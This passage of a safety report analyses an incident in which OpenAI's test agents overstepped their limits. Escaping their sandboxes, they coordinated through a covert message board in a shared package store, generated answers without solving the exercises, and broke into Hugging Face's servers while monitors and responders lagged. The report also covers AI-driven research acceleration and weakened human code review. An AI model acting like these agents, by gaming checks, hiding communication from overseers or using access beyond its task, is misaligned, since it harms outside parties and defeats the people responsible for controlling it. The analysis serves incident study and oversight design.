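Drift is harder to deal with, because a published framework can remain accurate while the controls it describes get weaker. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that developers periodically report how well the controls are working, which current AI rules do not generally require. The table lists the indicators they suggest and the kind of problem each could reveal.

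| Indicator | What a worsening trend could mean |
|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that monitors cover | Agents are doing more work where nobody is watching |
| Time from an alert to an intervention | Stop commands are arriving later |
| Agent-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity | Reviewers have less time for each change |
| Quality of a sample of reviews | Reviewers are relying more on the agent's explanations |
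| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxes | Temporary access is becoming permanent |

Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies' safety frameworks pay more attention to what a model can do than to how people deploy it, and that many safeguards for frontier AI are too new to have a record of how well they work in practice. Regular reports of such figures from several developers would begin to supply that record.

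Publishing everything would create a new risk, because attackers could use a detailed account of gaps in monitoring, and the agents might be able to use it too. The developers' documents treat such gaps as sensitive information to withhold from the monitored models, and an agent that can search the web could presumably read a public report. The researchers therefore recommend that the public see aggregated or redacted figures and that an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, see the full data in confidence.

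The auditor would need that data, because an average can hide the cases that matter most. If a company responds to 99 alerts in five minutes each and to one in ten hours, its average response time is about 11 minutes. That would look good in a public report, even though an agent had kept working for ten hours after the alert.

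## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents.

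OpenAI and a group of independent researchers each published an account on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the first signs in April to the clean-up in late July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

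Both accounts have limits. The independent researchers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so OpenAI is the only source for the history of missed warnings. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of it. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Warnings from May to July

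The trouble began during training, with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the internal package store from which agents download software. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file for its own task left a note in the store asking for someone to upload it. Other agents found such notes on 13 May and added their own, and the notes grew into a shared message board. The agents could do this without breaking into the store because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for it.

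The table follows OpenAI's account of what people could have noticed after that, and what they did.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's timeline lists none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning of the internal network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
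| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic brings down the package store, and responders find that agents have administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the store, removes the shared credentials from new runs and blocks the flaws it has found |
| 7 July | None | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts out the last of them on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
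| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual account activity in the package store | Responders start stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |

The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network. But when OpenAI repaired the store a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The repairs therefore fixed flaws in the software, and the agents that had exploited them resumed their activity.

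### The attack

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet and were leaving each other messages again. Wijk and colleagues trace the main message board to one agent, which had concluded that its exercise could not be solved as intended and posted asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

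Impossible exercises again seem to have driven the behaviour. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the expected answer to any exercise without solving it. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Although OpenAI used no such scorer, the agents spent most of the following days looking for ways to get past one, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

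The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and it judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail. Since most agents had both motives, the accounts may differ mostly in emphasis.

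On 10 July an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release internal files. Hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in, and they eventually ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, because none of the agents had mentioned running out of budget at that time. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

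### Coordination that nobody designed

The board is a clear case of emergence in the systems sense. OpenAI had planned for many separate agents, but together they formed an organisation that no single agent contained. The agents invented personal mailboxes, rules about who could change a shared file, and a system of holds and vetoes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and the agents it directed often passed parts of the work to others.

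Together, the agents also did things that no single agent could. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot observe how OpenAI scores it. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped, and later agents used it to plan further attempts. Several risked failing their own exercise to do this. The researchers judge that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of the group's results alone.

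OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the improvised boards grew out of that training. The company had encouraged cooperation in general, but not between agents that were supposed to be isolated. The traffic jam used earlier as an example of emergence is only a partial parallel, because drivers do not try to create a jam, whereas many of these agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective".

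It is easy to read too much into such language. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to a widely read essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that described "agent civilizations" whose members sacrificed themselves. Haldar would prefer the dry style of an air crash report. The agents did write about sacrifice in their messages. Those messages are evidence of what the agents wrote and what they did next, which is enough for a safety analysis.

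### Feedback through training and through the board

OpenAI erased the first board when it rebuilt the package store on 6 July, but agents had a new one within about two days. The research model behind most of these agents had gone through training while the old board existed. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. The reward makes whatever the model did along the way more likely in future, so if an agent completes a task with help from an unauthorised message, training can reinforce the messaging too.

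This would be a reinforcing loop, and OpenAI found some evidence of it when reviewing one of the training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data between agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also increased. The repair of 5 and 6 July removed the messages, but any habit the model had learned would have remained in the model.

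It is unclear how much the loop mattered, because nobody trained the same model without a board to see whether it would build one anyway. OpenAI says only that the earlier training "likely" made the idea more evident. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had started a different one a few hours before, and it worked out step by step that it could leave messages in the store. This behaviour is consistent with either a learned habit or a capable model finding a fairly obvious solution.

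In another loop, which operated within days, each post made the board more useful and easier to find, which brought in more agents and more posts. Success also drew agents in. About 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part in the Hugging Face attack before one of them confirmed that it could read the company's files, and over 90% took part afterwards. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued, and cited its peers' participation as a reason.

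The group also occasionally restrained its members. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea. This restraint acted as a balancing loop, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

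Material in the store also remained available to later agents. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator control. Stopping every agent from the first wave would not have removed that material.

### Where the time went

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists OpenAI's learning of the breach only a week after it happened among the main findings. The earlier delays were longer, since the first intrusion came 46 days after an internal team had seen the board in use and 14 days after the alert of 27 June. The next alert that OpenAI acted on came eight days after the first intrusion, and responders then started shutting down the runs within about five and a half hours. An immediate response to that alert would not have helped Hugging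 Face, because the attack on it had ended six days earlier. If someone had passed on the observation from May to a person who could act on it, OpenAI would have had more than six weeks to respond before the first intrusion.

Part of the explanation is where OpenAI had put its monitors. The company now says its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding and not on research runs, which is where the attack came from. The hazard analysis in the previous section drew on OpenAI's statement that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. That figure may well be accurate, but an outsider who read it as a measure of how closely OpenAI watched its agents would have been badly misled.

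According to OpenAI, the monitor it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate with hindsight, and an alert might not have been enough to prevent the breach. On 27 June staff received an alert, investigated it correctly and let the run continue. A new rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue seems more useful. Responders must now pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

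### Was it a normal accident?

Charles Perrow set out his theory of normal accidents in 1984, a few years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some accidents become unavoidable when a system combines interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot follow as they happen. Tight coupling leaves no time or slack to recover. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

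Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, since each device adds connections. He also thought such systems were nearly impossible to manage well, because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while their tight coupling requires fast responses that a central authority has set in advance. He concluded that society should redesign some technologies and abandon others.

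*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, treats the attack as a normal accident in Perrow's sense. It compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a student released to measure the size of the internet. The worm spread out of control and hit about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the network. It led to the creation of the first computer emergency response team, though a working international network of such teams took until about 2005. Unlike Perrow, the commentary concludes that society can choose to live with such accidents, learn from them and build the capacity to respond, and it warns against banning whole categories of experiments.

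This argument depends on the accidents continuing to do little harm, which nobody can guarantee. The commentary also wrongly states that the truth emerged weeks later in a conference talk, an error that matters to its case for better communication. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and disclosed it publicly the next day.

Perrow's first property fits the event well. OpenAI installed the package store to supply software safely, but the agents also used it as a message board and a way out to the internet. Engineers who thought of it only as a source of software would have struggled to see the danger. Tight coupling fits less well, because people had weeks in which to step in. WeLiveSecurity, a security vendor's news site, reports that OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference dispelled the idea that the attack happened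 at lightning speed. The site blames people for failing to control the agents. Coupling became tight on 11 July, when the agents got from stealing their first files to running code on Hugging Face's machines in under 12 hours.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson reject the idea that such accidents are unavoidable. They argue that engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is, and can choose less of both. The facts of this attack mostly support their view. OpenAI decided to let many runs share one store and one set of credentials, and to launch tens of thousands of agents at once. After the attack it removed the store from that research environment, initially blocked all outgoing connections and put the runs in stronger sandboxes, and it could have taken at least some of these steps in May.

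Agents got around the repairs of early July within days by finding new flaws. A defender of Perrow could cite this, and it is a good argument against relying on patches, but it does not show that redesign would have failed. Redesign does make some research harder. OpenAI had left these paths open because some research needs software packages or web pages, and that need will create pressure to loosen the new restrictions.

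### Misaligned agents or a badly built system

Another reading focuses on the agents' misalignment, meaning that they pursued something other than what their developers intended. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only one specific flaw in its target program, and agents often wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds. Across all the transcripts, the researchers found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a person, and no agent tried to.

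The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though every part met its requirements. This attack was different, because agents that break into another company have plainly not met theirs. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, calls the event a reason to take loss of control seriously. The attack fits this report's definition of loss of control for the days when OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, although the company could still stop them once it found out.

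Haldar, by contrast, calls the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem. The best evidence for his view comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. When it gave the same kind of model the same exercises, but with the instructions and supporting software used in its commercial products, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and a hundredfold drop might not be enough. If the number of agents joining the board fell by the same factor, about 12 of the 1,200 would still join, and it took only one agent to start the main board.

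OpenAI accepts both readings and has separate chapters of lessons for security and for alignment. It describes the attack as an outlier in which impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. The combination matters, since agents without the message board had achieved much less. But the attack is harder to accept as an outlier because, according to OpenAI's own timeline, agents had already attacked the package store or used it to reach the internet on 8 May, 26 May and 26 June.

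*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts such causes into three kinds: how developers built the system, the conditions in which it ran, and the agent's own errors of observation, understanding or decision. This sorting doesn't require choosing between the two readings. Training that rewarded unauthorised shortcuts was part of how OpenAI built the model, and the impossible exercises and shared store were conditions in which it ran. The agents' belief that a scorer read their transcripts was an error of understanding. Without it, they might have submitted their false answers and never attacked Hugging Face.

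The attack probably would not have happened if the agents had given up on impossible exercises. Preventing one run from leaving anything in the shared store for another to find would probably also have stopped it, unless the agents had found another channel. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented it too, if OpenAI had also asked why the agents were talking to each other. Any one of these changes would probably have been enough, so it makes little sense to single out one failure as the real cause. Some of the changes are easier to make than others. A company can remove a shared store in a day, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stays within its task.

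### Comparison with the hazard analysis of June 2026

A month before the attack, Carlucci and colleagues published their hazard analysis of coding agents inside a fictional AI company. The comparison below is this report's own and comes from neither investigation.

Their analysis includes a safety team that fails to stop an agent whose output is harmful, which resembles the advice of 27 June. It also includes a warning that never reaches the people who could act on it, which resembles the observation of 26 May. OpenAI now also plans to decide who may pause or end an activity after signs of misalignment, which is close to one of the duties that had no named owner in their analysis.

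The constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities is hard to satisfy in an evaluation like ExploitGym, which is meant to measure those capabilities. OpenAI had to choose a sandbox for a model whose hacking ability it had not yet measured. To meet the constraint, a company would have to build the sandbox for a model considerably more capable than it expects.

The analysis missed the central feature of the attack, which was that agents recruited and directed each other. Its control diagram has only one agent, so it could not represent this. The researchers had also chosen to study coding agents, which OpenAI monitored more closely than the research runs where the attack began.

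Even the matches are weak evidence for the method. Once people know what happened, a list of about 250 scenarios will match some part of almost any accident. Others had also noticed the problem of slow responses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company, in which monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. A fairer test would be to have analysts name the few weaknesses they consider most urgent, and to check that list after the next incident.

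### What a multi-agent analysis would add

Before the attack, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) had examined the risks of emergent behaviour among interacting AI agents in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They warn that a group of agents can behave badly even if each agent behaves well. They work through two imagined cases, an electricity grid and a welfare system, and look for patterns such as agents all trading the same way, colluding on prices without an agreement, or developing their own ways of communicating. They had no real incident to study. The attack on Hugging Face now provides one, though in a setting quite unlike theirs.

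An analyst applying this approach to OpenAI would start with the connections between agents, including unintended ones. The 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs, far too many to examine, but they did not need separate links because they could all reach the same package store. The analyst could therefore list the shared services and ask whether one run can leave something there that another can find. An analyst would have identified the package store this way without having to predict a flaw in its software.

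The approach would also change how people read tests of a single model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, and that most others would join a board they came across. A tester who ran 100 agents separately would have about a 1% chance of seeing a board start. With 30,000 agents running at once, the chance that at least one starts a board is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%.

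The most important behaviour in the group is then joining a board, which the tester would see only if one already existed. A better test would plant messages from other agents in the sandbox and count how many agents reply and how many follow an instruction they should refuse.

In a control diagram, the agents would appear as both controllers and controlled processes, since some of them gave orders that others carried out. An analyst could then use STPA to look for unsafe commands between agents, just as it is used for commands from people. The diagram would also have to cover a span of time, because training shaped the agents that ran in July and files in the store outlasted the agents that wrote them.

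As with a single agent, an analyst would have to use methods from security to find out which weaknesses a capable group of agents would exploit. OpenAI observes that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack routes that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. It is working towards having its own agents attack its defences continuously. To find such routes, these agents would need to share what they learn, so OpenAI would have to deliberately build a message board of the kind it has just removed.

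## AI that speeds up AI research

The loops behind the attack on Hugging Face ran for days or weeks. A slower loop connects each generation of AI models to the next. AI companies use their models for some of the coding and experiments involved in building better models, which can then do more of that work.

Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the term has no settled meaning. Some people use it for any technology that helps improve itself, and others use it only for technology that does so without people. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stayed the same.

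Hardly anyone disputes that the loop exists, but people disagree about how strong it is. Its strength matters for safety because a strong loop could produce several generations of models in the time that companies and governments had planned for one. People might also be more likely to lose control of systems that could build their own successors, as Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026.

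### The loop and its brakes

In its barest form, the reinforcing loop is:

better models → more research → more efficient software → better models

Software is more efficient if a developer needs less computing power to reach the same level of ability. Better models create another reinforcing loop by bringing in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Rivalry between states also drives investment.

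Several balancing loops work against this. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs. If AI produces ideas ten times as fast but the company has the same number of chips, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. The delay depends on how far clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. The economists cite one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive.

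More chips also need more electricity and more data centres, and building those provokes opposition. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic thinks shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to stall progress, because it has not seen progress flatten so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, because a balancing loop with a long delay may have little visible effect until the limit is close.

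Good ideas also get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research. Code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. People also check much of what AI produces, so more output means longer queues for review.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run then needs 50% + 5% = 55% of the original power, making it about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Further improvements to that process alone can never make the run more than twice as efficient as it was originally. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and an observer could easily mistake one for the start of a much larger gain.

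### The simplest model

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a model that reduces the dispute to a single number. Let *S* be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling *S* lets a company run twice as many equally able AI researchers on the same chips. Let *R* be all the research done so far. Then

*S* = *R*^*r*

where *r* is the return on research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles the efficiency of the software. The faster ideas get harder to find, the lower *r* is.

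Now suppose AI does all the research and the company buys no more hardware. The amount of research done per month is then proportional to the number of AI researchers, and so to *S*:

d*R*/d*t* = *k* × *S*

To double *S*, the company has to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the company also has twice as many AI researchers as it had at the same stage of the previous doubling, so the time needed changes by a factor of

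2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

For *r* = 1.2 this is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. For *r* = 0.8 it is about 1.19, so each takes 19% longer. At *r* = 1 the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder ideas, so the doubling time stays the same. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes a year.

| Time needed, in months | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
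|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Fifth doubling | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Tenth doubling | 57 | 12 | 4 |
| All ten doublings | 295 | 120 | 75 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. This takes a little over six years in the right-hand column and almost 25 in the left-hand one, though the two columns are similar for the first couple of years. At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so the equations reach infinite efficiency after about nine years. Real software could not do this, and the model allows it only because it sets no upper limit on efficiency.

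The model omits human review and queues for experiments, and it assumes that each discovery is useful at once, whereas a company needs months to train and test a new AI model. It also keeps *r* constant, although *r* would presumably fall as software approached its limits. These simplifications make the predicted progress too fast. The assumption of fixed hardware has the opposite effect, because companies are buying chips as quickly as they can.

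### What the past implies about *r*

Nobody can yet observe *r* under the conditions that the model assumes, so researchers estimate it from the past. When research effort grows at a steady rate, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that efficiency triples each year. Staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so

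*r* ≈ ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

This estimate is unhelpful because it falls exactly on the dividing line, and it is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of the annual gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put it at 2.5 times for the initial phase of training at frontier scale, and Ho (2026) puts it at ten times for the whole process of building a model. If effort still triples each year, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.8 and 2.1 respectively.

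Eth and Davidson conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research, which in this model means an *r* above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) extends their work and gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year.

Historical values of *r* may overstate the return on research at a company with fixed hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past software improvements helped mainly in larger training runs. If that continues, AI researchers could discover excellent methods that do little good until someone builds more data centres.

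### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

People still direct most AI research, so the simple model describes a possible future. To assess the present, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of three links. The loop sustains itself if

(return on research) × (extra research from a better model) × (better models from more efficient software) > 1.

The analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, to measure AI ability. The return on research is about 1, as above. Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so the last link has a strength of 6.5 in the economists' units. The remaining link must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

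For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The economists also think the engineers were probably exaggerating.

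They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. The claim that it is not yet strong enough depends heavily on the return on research. If Ho's tenfold estimate is right and the return is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. If the engineers also overstated their gain and it was really twofold, the gain per point would be about 4%, and the loop would fall short again. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise, because the latest points may have added much more than the early ones.

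Even a loop below the threshold amplifies improvements that come from outside it. With the economists' central figures, the strengths of the three links multiply to about 0.56. A 1% outside improvement, such as a discovery by a human researcher, would lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of 1% ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. Such a loop could more than double the effect of human research, but growth would still die down if the outside inputs stopped growing.

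### Anthropic's progress in 2026

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd judged that it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown a jump in ability, but Todd warned that this was a single data point and that an unusually large training run might explain it.

METR published better evidence on 5 November, after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff at the company's invitation. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports the main finding, that by October 2026 Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It found that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research,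 though with a lot of uncertainty.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which METR stated itself. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of the conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he added that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

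Informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat produced much higher numbers. Some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They may have been exaggerating, but their figures are also compatible with the lower ones, because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait as long as before for an experiment to finish.

METR's finding does not settle whether the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic's other inputs kept growing during the study, and the amplification calculated above could roughly double the pace of progress without crossing the threshold. A loop that had crossed it could look much the same for a year or two. Either way, faster progress leaves less time for safety work. A two-month safety review takes up a third of a six-month gap between models, but two-thirds of a three-month gap.

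Anthropic measures AI's role in its research by rating tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

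The rise is striking, but the share of work that AI leads is hard to convert into research speed. If AI finished that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. The measure is also new. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic based it on chat messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

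Spending is another clue to how much AI contributes to AI research. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if a company spends sensibly, the share of its research budget spent on running AI reflects how much it thinks AI contributes. However, no AI company publishes that share, and a company that is too enthusiastic about AI may not spend sensibly.

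In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects that Anthropic's June essay showed only faster coding under human control, and argues that human-level AI will need new ideas. METR's study partly answers him, since it measured the resulting models' ability rather than the amount of code. But it relied on easily checked tasks, so it does not rebut his second point. The model by Cunningham and colleagues also allows for AI progress to accelerate in coding and mathematics while other abilities improve slowly.

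### Human review as a brake that companies can release

The best measurements of a balancing loop come from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

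The company met its target after ten months. Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The researchers' more cautious estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone, is 1.46 times. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the tools may not explain all of even this smaller increase. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company was keen on AI and placed no limit on spending.

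The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. If each change had needed as much human attention as before, and the reviewers had no time to spare, the volume could have risen only 1.5 times as well. What happened instead was that the company changed how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
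| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total volume grew to 3.1 times its original size and the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%.

Review slowed the work somewhat, as changes written with AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to approval. But the company mainly responded to the queue by letting more code skip human review. An analyst who had modelled human review as a fixed limit would have underestimated how much code the company could produce.

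The data show no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow a change written with AI. He and colleagues caution that these measures do not capture defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain. The data also come from a company whose software does not train or monitor AI models. An unnoticed flaw could do more damage in software used for those purposes.

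The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had also become the constraint at Anthropic by June. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, and another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, about 50 of which reached a person.

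Developers disagree about whether to keep human code review as a brake on AI-driven work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that considers human review the obstacle to faster work and another that wants people involved at every step. The software company StrongDM is in the first camp, and its instructions to agents forbid people to review code.

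The limits on AI research therefore differ in how easily a company can remove them. Managers can drop a requirement for human review in an afternoon, but they cannot get a power station built that quickly. Human review is the first limit to go, and it is also the one that protects against the loss of human scrutiny discussed in the hazard analysis. A forecast that counts human review among the limits on AI progress should allow for the possibility that companies will remove it.

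### What a capability forecast gains

Forecasters often extend a past trend in test scores or ask experts for a probability. In August 2025 METR asked whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting, gave it 8%. The two groups might have disagreed about chips, ideas or review, but a reader cannot tell which from the probabilities.

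Mapping the loops turns such a disagreement into questions about particular links. In a note for METR (2026), two of the September paper's economists explain that they study the loop to learn whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate. The September paper lists data that companies could publish. The table adds human review, which He and colleagues show a company can measure.

| Link | A way to measure it | What is publicly known |
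|---|---|---|
| Research to better software | Compare growth in efficiency with growth in staff, chips and spending | Estimates of *r* on both sides of 1 |
| Better models to more research | Give randomly chosen teams a better model and compare their progress | Mostly employees' own estimates |
| Ideas to tested results | Vary the researchers and the chips available to each team | Inconclusive |
| Written code to approved code | Track waiting times and the share of changes that people read | Detailed figures from one ordinary company |

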